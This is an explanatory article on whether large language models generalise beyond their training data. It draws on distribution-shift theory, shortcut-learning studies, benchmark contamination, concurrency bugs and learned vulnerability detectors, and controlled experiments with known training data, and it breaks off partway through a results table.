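# Whether large language models generalise beyond their training data: evidence from data races, program analysis and unfamiliar tasks

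## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to continue text. Its developers adjust its internal numbers until its predictions of the next word fit an enormous collection of writing and code, then train it further on sample answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions. Generalisation is success on inputs that were not in this training data. Models clearly generalise to some extent, since they answer questions that nobody has phrased in quite the same words before. Researchers disagree about how far this extends, especially to tasks unlike anything in the training data. Much of the evidence comes from programming, particularly from data races, a kind of bug in programs that do several things at once. A tool or an experienced developer can often determine whether a model's answer about a data race is right.

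### Training distribution and test distribution

Machine-learning theory describes the problem with two probability distributions. The training distribution, P, is the range and relative frequency of the examples a model was trained on. The test distribution, Q, is the range and relative frequency of the examples it is given afterwards. The expected error of a model h under P, written err_P(h), is the probability that h gets a random example from P wrong, and err_Q(h) is the same probability for Q. A developer who sets aside a random tenth of the data and scores the model on it estimates err_P(h) but does not directly measure err_Q(h).

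Any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is a distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. For example, a model that learned to find bugs in small teaching programs might be used on an operating system, where what counts as a bug is the same. Under concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, as it does for "Who is the prime minister?" when a new one takes office. No model can handle concept shift unless the input indicates the new rule, so a failure there is poor evidence about the model's ability to generalise.

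*Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) also lists label shift, a change in the proportions of the answers, which matters for bug finding. Suppose a tool flags 90% of faulty functions and 10% of sound ones. On a test set where half the functions are faulty, 90% of its reports are correct. In real code with one faulty function per thousand, fewer than 1% of its reports are correct, and the rest are false positives (reports of a bug where there is none).

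Collecting more training data yields more examples of a rare input, but none of an input that has probability zero under P. An input with a probability of one in ten million appears about a hundred times in a billion training examples, and about a thousand times in ten billion. In practice the distinction is not sharp, because an input with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly be missing from a billion examples too. The term out-of-distribution (OOD) describes inputs or tasks that are absent from the training distribution or very rare in it.

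### A bound on the error, and why it helps so little

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier that learned from one source will work on another. Their running example is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then has to serve a new user. For a yes-or-no classifier h from some class H of possible classifiers, they proved that

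err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The middle term is a divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of inputs from P and some fraction of inputs from Q. The divergence d(P, Q) is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair in H. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of err_P and err_Q that any single classifier in H achieves. In an invented example, the filter errs on 3% of the old mail, the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 2% of the old mail and 12% of the new, and the filter with the best joint error errs on 1% of the old and 2% of the new. The error on the new user's mail is then at most 3 + 10 + 3 = 16%.

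The proof uses the best joint classifier, h*. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, the rate at which they disagree is at most half the divergence higher on Q than on P. On P, that rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these up gives the bound.

The theorem gives little assurance about a web-scale model. It covers yes-or-no classification with a class of limited complexity, and *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that the largest gap is hard to estimate even there. A bigger problem is the size of H. A network with billions of adjustable numbers can represent so many classifiers that some pair will disagree on nearly everything in Q and almost nothing in P. The divergence is then close to its maximum of 2. Since the bound includes half the divergence, it limits the error rate only to about 100%, which is true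 of any model.

Estimating d from samples has the same problem. The full theorem of Ben-David and colleagues adds an allowance for this, which grows with the VC dimension of H (the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way). For a VC dimension of one billion, keeping the allowance under ten percentage points would take roughly a hundred trillion examples from each distribution. Computing λ requires correct answers from Q, and anyone who has plenty of those can measure the error on Q directly.

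The bound is an upper limit, and a model's true error on Q may be far below it, so this kind of theory does not predict failure. Whether a model generalises to Q has to be tested by experiment.

### New combinations of familiar parts

The most important kind of novelty for an LLM is probably a new combination of familiar parts. For example, 1,000 locking patterns (ways code takes and releases the locks that keep other parts of a program out) and 1,000 object lifetimes (ways a program creates, passes around and frees a piece of memory) make a million possible pairs. A corpus of 50,000 examples, each showing one pair, covers at most 5% of them, even though each locking pattern and each lifetime appears 50 times on average. If each pair can also occur in 100 different surroundings, the same corpus covers at most 0.05% of the combinations.

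*Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) defines this situation as one where the training data cover the distribution of each feature separately but may not cover their joint distribution. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) extends the condition to any number of attributes. The test set contains new combinations of attribute values, but each individual value also appears in the training set.

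Whether a model can handle combinations it has not seen depends on how the parts interact. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with the right answer in each cell. If every answer is arbitrary, the cells seen in training hold no information about the others. If a simple rule generates the answers, a few cells may be enough to determine the rest, and *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* proves a result of this type for one simple family of predictors under stated assumptions about structure. Locks and lifetimes are closer to the second case, because much of the table follows from the rule that no thread may free an object while another is still using it. A model that has learned this rule can fill in the million pairs, but a model that has learned only the 50,000 examples, or a shortcut (a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general), cannot.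 The two models may still score the same on familiar pairs.

Experiments have found both memorisation and generalisation. *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018) reported that image generators trained on only 10 to 20 combinations of features reproduced those almost exactly, but began to produce new combinations once the training set held more. For transformers, the network design behind today's LLMs, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) widened the gap between training pairs and test pairs in steps. Accuracy fell gradually as the gap grew, with no sudden drop at the edge of the training data, whether models answered at once or worked step by step. A related test changed which components appeared in which positions. Some of the loss in accuracy there came from less varied training examples, but a smaller, still significant loss remained when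 the variety was equal.

### Why outsiders cannot say what is new to a frontier model

All of these experiments require knowing P, but only the laboratory that built a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) knows P for that model. The programmer Alex Gaynor wrote in *Generality* in March 2025 that effectively no LLM comes with enough published information about its training data to tell whether a given test has leaked into it. Even with access to the data, some difficulties would remain. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that, besides the data being proprietary, the models' broad coverage and several phases of training make it ambiguous what "the" training distribution is. For example, a document that appears once among trillions of words and a problem that a model was trained on thousands of times in a later phase are both in the training data, but in very different senses. *Domain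 Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also calls the boundary of the distribution blurry for models trained on web-scale text.

Researchers can measure how much a test overlaps with a model's training data when that data is open. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take in images as well as text, estimated with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models have an overlap of no more than 5% with its unusual images. For closed models, researchers have to infer novelty from indirect signs.

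The most obvious danger is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Developers usually screen for it by searching for matching strings, which misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the whole post-training dataset of Olmo 3, a model with open data, for items that match a test question in content but not in wording. Training models on such duplicates raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, the gain was about as large as that from exact copies. Training on items that only shared a topic with the test brought no such gain. A good score on an unseen question can therefore reflect practice on that test's style of question, which string matching would not detect.

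Researchers make do with four stand-ins for material that is truly out-of-distribution.

Material from after the training cutoff, the date at which data collection ended, is the easiest to defend as unseen. If the date is right, the text itself cannot have been in the corpus, but its content may have been, since a bug reported this month can be essentially the same as one from 2015. Old bugs in public code that nobody had noticed are an intermediate case, because a model may well have seen the faulty lines many times but no description of the fault. Material from after one model's cutoff may also no longer count as unseen for the next model, whose cutoff falls later.

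Another approach is to alter a familiar task so that a memorised answer no longer fits. The 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* relied on a well-known example, puzzles about stacking coloured blocks. The largest models' scores at the time fell to almost zero once researchers disguised the wording. The essay also shows how such changes can mislead. Some disguises used words such as "feast" for an action on objects, which conflicts with ordinary English usage and would confuse people too. According to a later note in the essay, o1-preview, a model from September 2024, did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles.

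Rare formats present a familiar task in an unfamiliar form, such as a common question written in an obscure notation. The cleanest tests use a model whose training data are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on children's stories that GPT-4 had generated and that should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words, so they could control the size of the shift. Typos are common on the web, so a format that is OOD for this model is routine for one trained on web text.

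Finally, researchers test generalisation with tasks they invent. The best known is ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. The essay from 2024 counted ARC among the clearest weaknesses of LLMs, but "Claude Opus 5" (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports that this model scored 97.5% on the first edition. Invented tasks guard well against memorised answers, at least until people publish them and developers train on similar ones. But ARC's puzzles use grids, colours, counting and symmetry, all of which the models know, so success may again come from combining familiar ideas in new ways.

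### Interpolation, extrapolation and an undefined boundary

Jeremy Howard, who teaches machine learning at fast.ai and built an influential early language model in 2018, takes the sceptical view in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding*, an interview released in March 2026. He asks whether LLMs can "really extrapolate outside the training distribution" and answers, "no, they can't". He grants that they interpolate, or fill in between things they have seen, well enough to look creative. He later softens the claim, saying that such a model can go outside its training distribution but will not do it well.

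Howard argues by analogy with fitting a curve to points. A parabola fitted to the sine curve at 0, π/2 and π stays close to it between those points. At π/4, for example, the parabola gives 0.75, where the true value is 0.71. Outside that range, at 2π, it gives −8, where the true value is 0. Howard holds that an LLM does the same in many more dimensions.

Several times a day in his own research, Howard sees models turn from very clever to "worse than stupid", and he takes this as the moment the conversation has left the training data. When he asks for a design with few precedents, he gets one that resembles something familiar on the surface. He also discusses a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that Anthropic's Claude wrote in the language Rust, and that Anthropic presented as independent work. Howard replies that LLVM, the widely used compiler framework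 that Chris Lattner created, was in the training data many times over. He adds that the new compiler repeats a design choice that Lattner now regards as a mistake and that, by Howard's account, no other compiler shares. The shared mistake is good evidence that Claude borrowed that design choice, but weaker evidence that it borrowed the rest of the program. Howard's daily experience also involves no comparison with tasks that he had marked as new beforehand.

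The forum post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* reproduces these passages, and a commenter there raises the main objection, which is that LLMs combine attributes that each appeared in training but never together. If such combinations count as inside the distribution, and the distribution covers much of human writing, it is hard to name anything outside it. Saying after a failure that the model left the distribution explains nothing unless someone could have predicted the failure. The commenter suspects that many of these failures come from missing context, which would make them failures of instruction. Another commenter doubts that there is a hard boundary, arguing that anything more than a lookup table extrapolates a little and that each generation of models has extrapolated further.

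In the strict geometric sense, a new point is an interpolation only if it lies within the region that the training points enclose. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues with Randall Balestriero and Jérôme Pesenti that in high dimensions everything is extrapolation, a view that the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk discussed in an earlier episode. With 1,000 random training points, a new point has about a 99.8% chance of falling between the smallest and largest values seen on any one measurement. The chance that it does so on 1,000 independent measurements at once is about 14%, and on 10,000 it is about two in a billion. Lying within the enclosed region is a stricter condition still. Real text has far more structure than random points, but by this definition nearly every correct answer an LLM gives is an extrapolation, and Howard's claim, taken literally, is false.

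He presumably means, more loosely, that performance drops sharply as tasks become less like the training data. That claim is worth testing and could turn out to be false. To test it, someone has to specify in advance which tasks are unfamiliar, using one of the four stand-ins or known training data.

### Data races and program analysis

Concurrent programs suit such tests because the rule for one important class of bug is exact, and programs can break it in almost unlimited ways. A concurrent program runs several threads, which are sequences of instructions that share the same memory. If two threads each add one to a counter at 5, each thread first reads the counter and then, in a separate step, writes back the value plus one.

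| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 5 | | 5 |
| 2 | | reads 5 | 5 |
| 3 | writes 6 | | 6 |
| 4 | | writes 6 | 6 |

The counter should be at 7, but one update was lost. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes. An interleaving is one possible order of the steps of several threads. With two steps per thread, there are six interleavings. The counter ends at 7 in the two where one thread finishes before the other starts, and at 6 in the other four. With twenty steps per thread, there are about 138 billion interleavings. The usual fix is a lock, which makes one thread wait until the other has finished both steps.

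Some concurrency bugs are not data races. Luu's *Notes on concurrency bugs* describes a bug in the database MySQL in which one thread checks that a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) is not empty and then uses it, but another thread can empty it in between. Locking the check and the use separately would remove the data race but not the bug. If the second thread frees the memory, the result is a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. This use-after-free arises only from the combination of the locking pattern and the object's lifetime.

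Program analysis means working out what a program can do. Static analysis does this from the code alone. It can cover paths that no test has run, but for all but small programs it has to approximate, so it reports some bugs that could never happen and may miss others. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what its threads do. Its reports are based on real executions, but it has no information about code that did not run. It can be quick. Luu quotes an account of a race in the Chrome browser that engineers had pursued for more than six months before a dynamic race detector found the cause in a 30-minute run. Model checking automatically explores a program's possible states to test whether a stated property always holds. It is more thorough, but threads can interleave in so many ways that it soon needs a lot of computation.

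Concurrency bugs stay hidden because the order of operations that triggers them may occur only once in a million runs, and a developer who goes looking may be unable to reproduce it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average before being fixed, while the 1,188 race conditions among them lasted 5.1 years on average, with a median of 2.6. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, checked 200 concurrency bugs by hand and found an average of 1,258 days, about 3.4 years, against 765 days for typical kernel bugs. The two averages for concurrency bugs differ partly because Qu sorted bugs by keywords in the developers' notes and covered two decades of fixes, while Gong and colleagues' sample spans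 four and a half years and includes deadlocks, in which threads block one another permanently. Timing is only part of the difficulty. Gong and colleagues found that 27.5% of their bugs appear only when a particular hardware interrupt arrives, and that 45% cannot appear at all in the virtual machines used by Syzbot, the main automated testing service for the kernel. Yet 98.5% need no more than two threads, and people reading or debugging the code found about two thirds of the 85 bugs whose discovery could be traced.

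## How earlier machine-learning systems failed on unfamiliar data

Before general-purpose chatbots, researchers usually trained a network for one task on one published dataset. They knew what data it had learned from, so they could build tests that differed from that data in a chosen way. Between 2017 and 2024, they repeatedly found that networks trained on photographs, sentences or code scored well on examples set aside from their own dataset but much worse on examples from elsewhere. Part of this drop was not a failure to generalise, because some of the new tests were harder than the old ones and some of the old tests had wrong labels.

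### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, traced many of these failures to shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. All three also work on new pictures from the same source, so an ordinary test cannot show which one the network uses. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

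Wildlife photographs offer a similar shortcut. Biologists leave camera traps, which fire when they sense heat or motion, at fixed spots for months, so the background hardly changes. Each spot also has its own mix of species. Suppose one camera faces a large rock and mostly photographs coyotes. During training, a network gets credit for answering "coyote" whenever it detects the rock, which is easier to detect than a blurred animal at night. Because that answer is usually right, the network makes few errors from which it could learn what a coyote looks like. The rule also works on new pictures from the same camera, but not on pictures from a camera with no rock in view.

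Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect with 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested it on the same cameras' pictures from odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine other cameras. The network misidentified 19.06% of the animals at the familiar cameras and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so label shift probably explains little of the difference.

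When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar cameras and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, as one would expect if the background was part of the problem. But the error rate at new cameras was still more than double, and camera type, lighting and viewing angle also differ from place to place, so the background is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Researchers are still working on the problem. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a model designed to transfer between regions and tests it on these pictures and others from the Serengeti.

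Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data rarely removes a shortcut, because most cows stand on grass even in a larger collection of photographs. They also point out that the networks do generalise, but not in the intended direction. For example, image classifiers of the time labelled some abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, although the patterns were unlike any picture in their training data.

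### A second test set for ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on new photographs while trying to avoid any distribution shift. ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs on which researchers trained and compared most image classifiers of the 2010s. The researchers collected 10,000 new test photographs by the original procedure. They used the same website, Flickr, and a similar range of upload dates, and they hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Most models were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the original test set. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

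Chance could account for only about one point with a test of this size. Another suspect was the years that researchers had spent tuning models against the old test set. If that had inflated the scores, the newest models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. In fact the scores followed a straight line,

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point of progress on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

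That left some difference between the photographs. Recht and colleagues had recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class, and they built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool. On the set with an average selection frequency of 0.93, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. They scored 3.2 points lower on the set averaging 0.85, and 11.8 points lower on the set averaging 0.73, which was the closest match to the original.

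Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in that match. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the selection frequencies were noisy. A picture could get into the new set because it scored high by chance, so the new pictures were on average less typical of their class than they seemed. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for the noise, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop remained unexplained.

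Most of the drop therefore came from a harder test. A test that is harder for networks is not necessarily harder for people, however. Recht and colleagues had also re-collected a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, and people did about as well on its difficult new images as on the old ones. When any model, including an LLM, scores lower on an unfamiliar test than on a familiar one, the unfamiliar test may simply be harder, unless someone has checked that the two are equally difficult.

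### Word overlap instead of inference

Language classifiers took shortcuts too. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence implies another. The standard training set, MNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI treat a sentence as implying any other sentence built from its words. They found that the training data encourage this, with 2,158 pairs that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model can handle them with a second shortcut, which is to treat a "not" in the first sentence as a sign that the two sentences contradict each other.

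Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. For example, it wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, a Google transformer that was then among the best language models and scored 84% on MNLI. All four were almost always right where the overlap rule works, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it fails. On pairs that swap subject and object, BERT scored 0%. Guessing would give 50%, so scores this far below it are good evidence that the models had learned a wrong rule. People also found HANS harder than MNLI (online workers averaged 76%, three linguists 97%), but the workers did equally well on both halves.

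McCoy and colleagues then enlarged the training data by about 8%, adding 30,000 pairs built on the same templates, and BERT did very well on HANS. To check whether it had just memorised the templates, they left some out of training. BERT handled several of those correctly, but after seeing many misleading passive sentences and no valid ones, it got every valid passive sentence wrong. The same network could learn a better rule or a new shortcut, depending on which examples it saw.

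### New combinations of commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested recurrent networks, the usual design for language before transformers, on new combinations of familiar parts. Its SCAN dataset contains 20,910 commands built from a 13-word vocabulary, such as "jump left" or "walk twice and run", each paired with the sequence of actions it stands for. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of the network in each experiment.

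When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. Lake and Baroni then trained networks only on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48. The best average accuracy was 20.8%. In a third experiment, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The best network carried out commands like "jump twice" correctly 1.2% of the time.

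The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy, because the action of turning left also occurs inside other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many contexts. Accuracy on "jump" rose to 38.3% when the training data included eight different combined commands containing it, 77.8% with sixteen and 88.4% with thirty-two. The networks therefore generalised, but they needed far more examples than a person who understands "twice". In one of the odder errors, a network that mastered nearly all the "turn left" commands got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

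The "jump" test may be unfair. Lake and Baroni concede that a network may have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up used only familiar words in new arrangements, such as "jump around right", and again concluded that the networks did not learn to compose. Another follow-up found that convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, did better but made equally unsystematic errors.

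SCAN is weak evidence about LLMs, because the ordinary text they are trained on includes "jump twice" and many similar phrases. The transformer experiments of 2026 described earlier controlled which combinations appeared in training, and performance did not collapse as it had with "jump".

### Learned bug detectors

From about 2018, researchers trained networks to label code as vulnerable or safe, and some reported accuracies of up to 95%. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, tested four such detectors on real code, including a new dataset from the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system. They compared F1 scores, which are the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reports that are right) and recall (the share of bugs found) and are high only when both are high.

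One of the detectors, VulDeePecker, had a published F1 of 85.4% but scored 12.18% on the Chromium and Debian code, where only about one in nine of its reports was correct. Across all the detectors and datasets, F1 fell by about 73% on average.

Duplicates had inflated the published scores. VulDeePecker cuts a program down to the lines around a risky operation and replaces most names with placeholders such as VAR1, so different programs often become identical. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 67% of its examples were duplicates, so many test examples could also be in the training set. The models also appeared to rely on features unrelated to the bugs, such as particular function names, according to tools that estimate which parts of the input drive a prediction.

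Retraining on real code barely helped VulDeePecker. Its F1 on the Chromium and Debian code rose only to 15.7%, so unfamiliar data was not its main problem. Its original training data was mostly short, simplified examples, while a real bug may depend on how several distant pieces of code interact. Vulnerable functions are also rare in real code, which lowers precision and therefore F1.

Later detectors started from language models trained on code, and their scores looked better. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined the datasets behind those scores in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. Most datasets label every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, although developers often tidy up nearby code in the same change. According to an earlier manual check, only about 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, a popular dataset, were vulnerable. Exact copies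 of training examples made up 12.7% of its vulnerable test functions. Its data was also split into training and test sets at random, so a detector could train on later code and be tested on earlier code.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 non-vulnerable functions. They removed duplicates, kept only the better-supported labels, and put the newest code in the test set. The results for StarCoder2, an open code model with seven billion parameters, were as follows:

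| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Accuracy | Bugs missed at 0.5% false positives or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 96.20% | 69.14% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 97.09% | 96.83% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 97.02% | 89.64% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that labelled every function sound would score 97.3% on PrimeVul. The last column is closer to what a developer cares about. In the bottom row, StarCoder2 finds about 72 of the 695 vulnerable test functions and wrongly flags up to 126 sound ones.

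The often-quoted fall from 68% to 3% exaggerates the failure to generalise. A model trained on BigVul learns to predict BigVul's labels, which mostly mean "a security fix changed this function". PrimeVul's labels mean something different, so much of the drop is concept shift. The 18% figure is fairer, though still poor. PrimeVul also has a lower share of vulnerable functions, which lowers F1, but giving the rare vulnerable examples more weight in training made little difference with another model.

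Ding and colleagues also paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, where the two shared at least 80% of their text. Random guessing would classify both functions correctly in 25% of pairs. StarCoder2, even after training on PrimeVul, did so in only 2.30%, and it labelled both versions safe in 88.30%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did no better than chance when it reasoned step by step. A detector that gives both versions the same answer has probably judged the code's general appearance rather than the few characters that make it unsafe.

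*Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) also reports that models struggled with software projects absent from their training data, and suggests that a yes-or-no label may be too simple. Such a label is too simple for concurrency bugs. Ding and colleagues list race conditions among the faults that often cannot be recognised from a single function, because they arise from how several functions interact.

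The weakness persisted in February 2026, at least in mid-sized open models given only fragments of code. *SecCodePRM* (2026) tested models on incomplete code, and GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, missed many vulnerabilities. A much smaller model, with seven billion parameters and special security training, did best. This is weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026, which can read the rest of the program and run it.

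### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models can tie on a test and still have learned different rules, as the stars and moons showed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, made this a general criticism of how developers build models. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. (An underspecified prompt, which leaves out information about the wanted result, is a separate matter.)

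Training starts from random numbers and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same wildlife photographs can produce networks that follow different rules. Suppose one network identifies a coyote by its outline and the other by the rock. If both get 81% on the familiar cameras, the developer has no reason to prefer either and may release the one that relies on the rock. A larger test from the same cameras would not help, because the rock predicts the coyote there too. The test would need photographs on which the two rules give different answers, and someone would have to suspect the rock before building it.

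Such differences do occur between runs. *Jump to better conclusions* cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained many identical recurrent networks from different random starting points, and only a small number learned to compose functions. On the re-collected ImageNet, by contrast, models kept almost the same ranking, so the old scores were a good guide to the new ones. The new photographs differed only slightly from the old and probably contained the same shortcuts. Whether models with equal test scores will also perform equally on new data seems to depend on whether the shortcuts still work there.

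### CLIP and the effect of broader training data

In 2021 a much broader training set brought a large improvement. OpenAI trained CLIP on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each possible class and picking the best match, with no training on ImageNet's own examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared CLIP with ordinary ImageNet classifiers on seven datasets of natural variations, including sketches and unusual views. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these datasets by up to 75%. For example, if an ordinary classifier lost 20 points, the best CLIP model would lose about five.

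Researchers disagreed about whether CLIP's robustness came from its captions or its training images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) trained CLIP-style models on a captioned part of ImageNet and ordinary classifiers on the same images. Both lost about the same amount of accuracy under distribution shift, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP, which suggests that the images were responsible. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues for the captions.

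If CLIP's training images explain its robustness, the reason may simply be that they included pictures like those in the tests. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). For each test set, they removed the training images that resembled it more closely than ImageNet's own images do, and retrained CLIP on the rest. Its performance hardly dropped, and it remained far more robust than ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, so near-copies of the test images were not the reason for its success.

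The next year, the same group cut the training data more drastically. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they sorted images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings and paintings. A CLIP model trained on only one category generalised to the other about as poorly as an ImageNet classifier does.

The two results are compatible. The earlier experiment removed the closest matches to a test set of sketches, which left plenty of other drawings, while in the later one researchers removed every drawing they could find. CLIP apparently could recognise a sketch unlike any particular sketch in its training data, but only if it had learned from drawings of some kind. Much of its apparent generalisation to a new style involved a style already present in its training data from the web.

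## Experiments in which the training data are known

The CLIP experiments controlled the training data by removing images from a web collection, so they depended on the researchers finding every drawing in it. It is harder to establish what a language model was trained on. When a published model gets a slightly altered word problem wrong, outsiders cannot tell how many similar problems were in its training data. A search through an open corpus can miss reworded copies, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on new material does not remove what the model learned before. To be certain what a model was trained on, researchers have to generate all the training data by a known rule and train a network on it from scratch.

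Researchers can usually afford experiments with known training data only for small models. The models described here have between 62,000 and three billion parameters, and they learned from number pairs, letter strings or planetary positions instead of ordinary text. Researchers cannot explain a new task to these models in English, and the training data do not include the same idea in thousands of different settings, as an LLM's do. If such a model fails on something new, the cause may be the narrow data rather than the way transformers learn.

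### Mixtures of functions

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no further training. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) studies it in a transformer with 9.5 million parameters, trained on about a billion sequences of the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. Each sequence used a single new function f from one of two families, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it.

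In one mixture, half the functions were weighted sums of 20 inputs with 20 random weights, and the other half had only two nonzero weights each. Sixteen examples are too few to determine 20 unknown weights but normally enough to find two, so a good predictor has to work out which family a function belongs to. The network learned to do this, and was about as accurate on each family as a network trained on that family alone. Those specialised networks were close to the statistical optimum on their own family but did badly on the other, although both families are linear.

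The researchers then tested functions outside the training mixture. A network trained on straight lines and cosine waves could continue either, so they gave it weighted averages of the two. An equal mix of 2x and cos(2πx), for example, has the value 1.5 at x = 1. The predictions were reasonable when the line or the wave made up most of the average, but erratic when both contributed substantially. The network also failed on waves with extreme frequencies, though it handled moderately rare ones well. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and fewer than one in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5, so the whole training set contained at most about 100 such waves.

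The network arguably had no reason to do better. Every sequence in its training came from a line or a wave, never both, so its training data implied that mixtures do not occur. A statistician who believed this would also have no sensible way to continue a sum of the two. The experiment is good evidence that the network did not work out by itself that functions can be added. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, because their training text contains sums of every kind. Yadlowsky and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to language. They tried a version that treated numbers as tokens, the units in which a language model processes text, but it barely learned even the training data.

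### New tasks, lengths and formats

LLMs often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks that learn such steps can apply them to something new. The networks worked mostly on four-letter strings, with two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. Each training example contained a string, two operations, the string after the first operation and the final answer.

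On combinations from its training, a network got every example completely right. The results for combinations that the researchers had left out were as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate step right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
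| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

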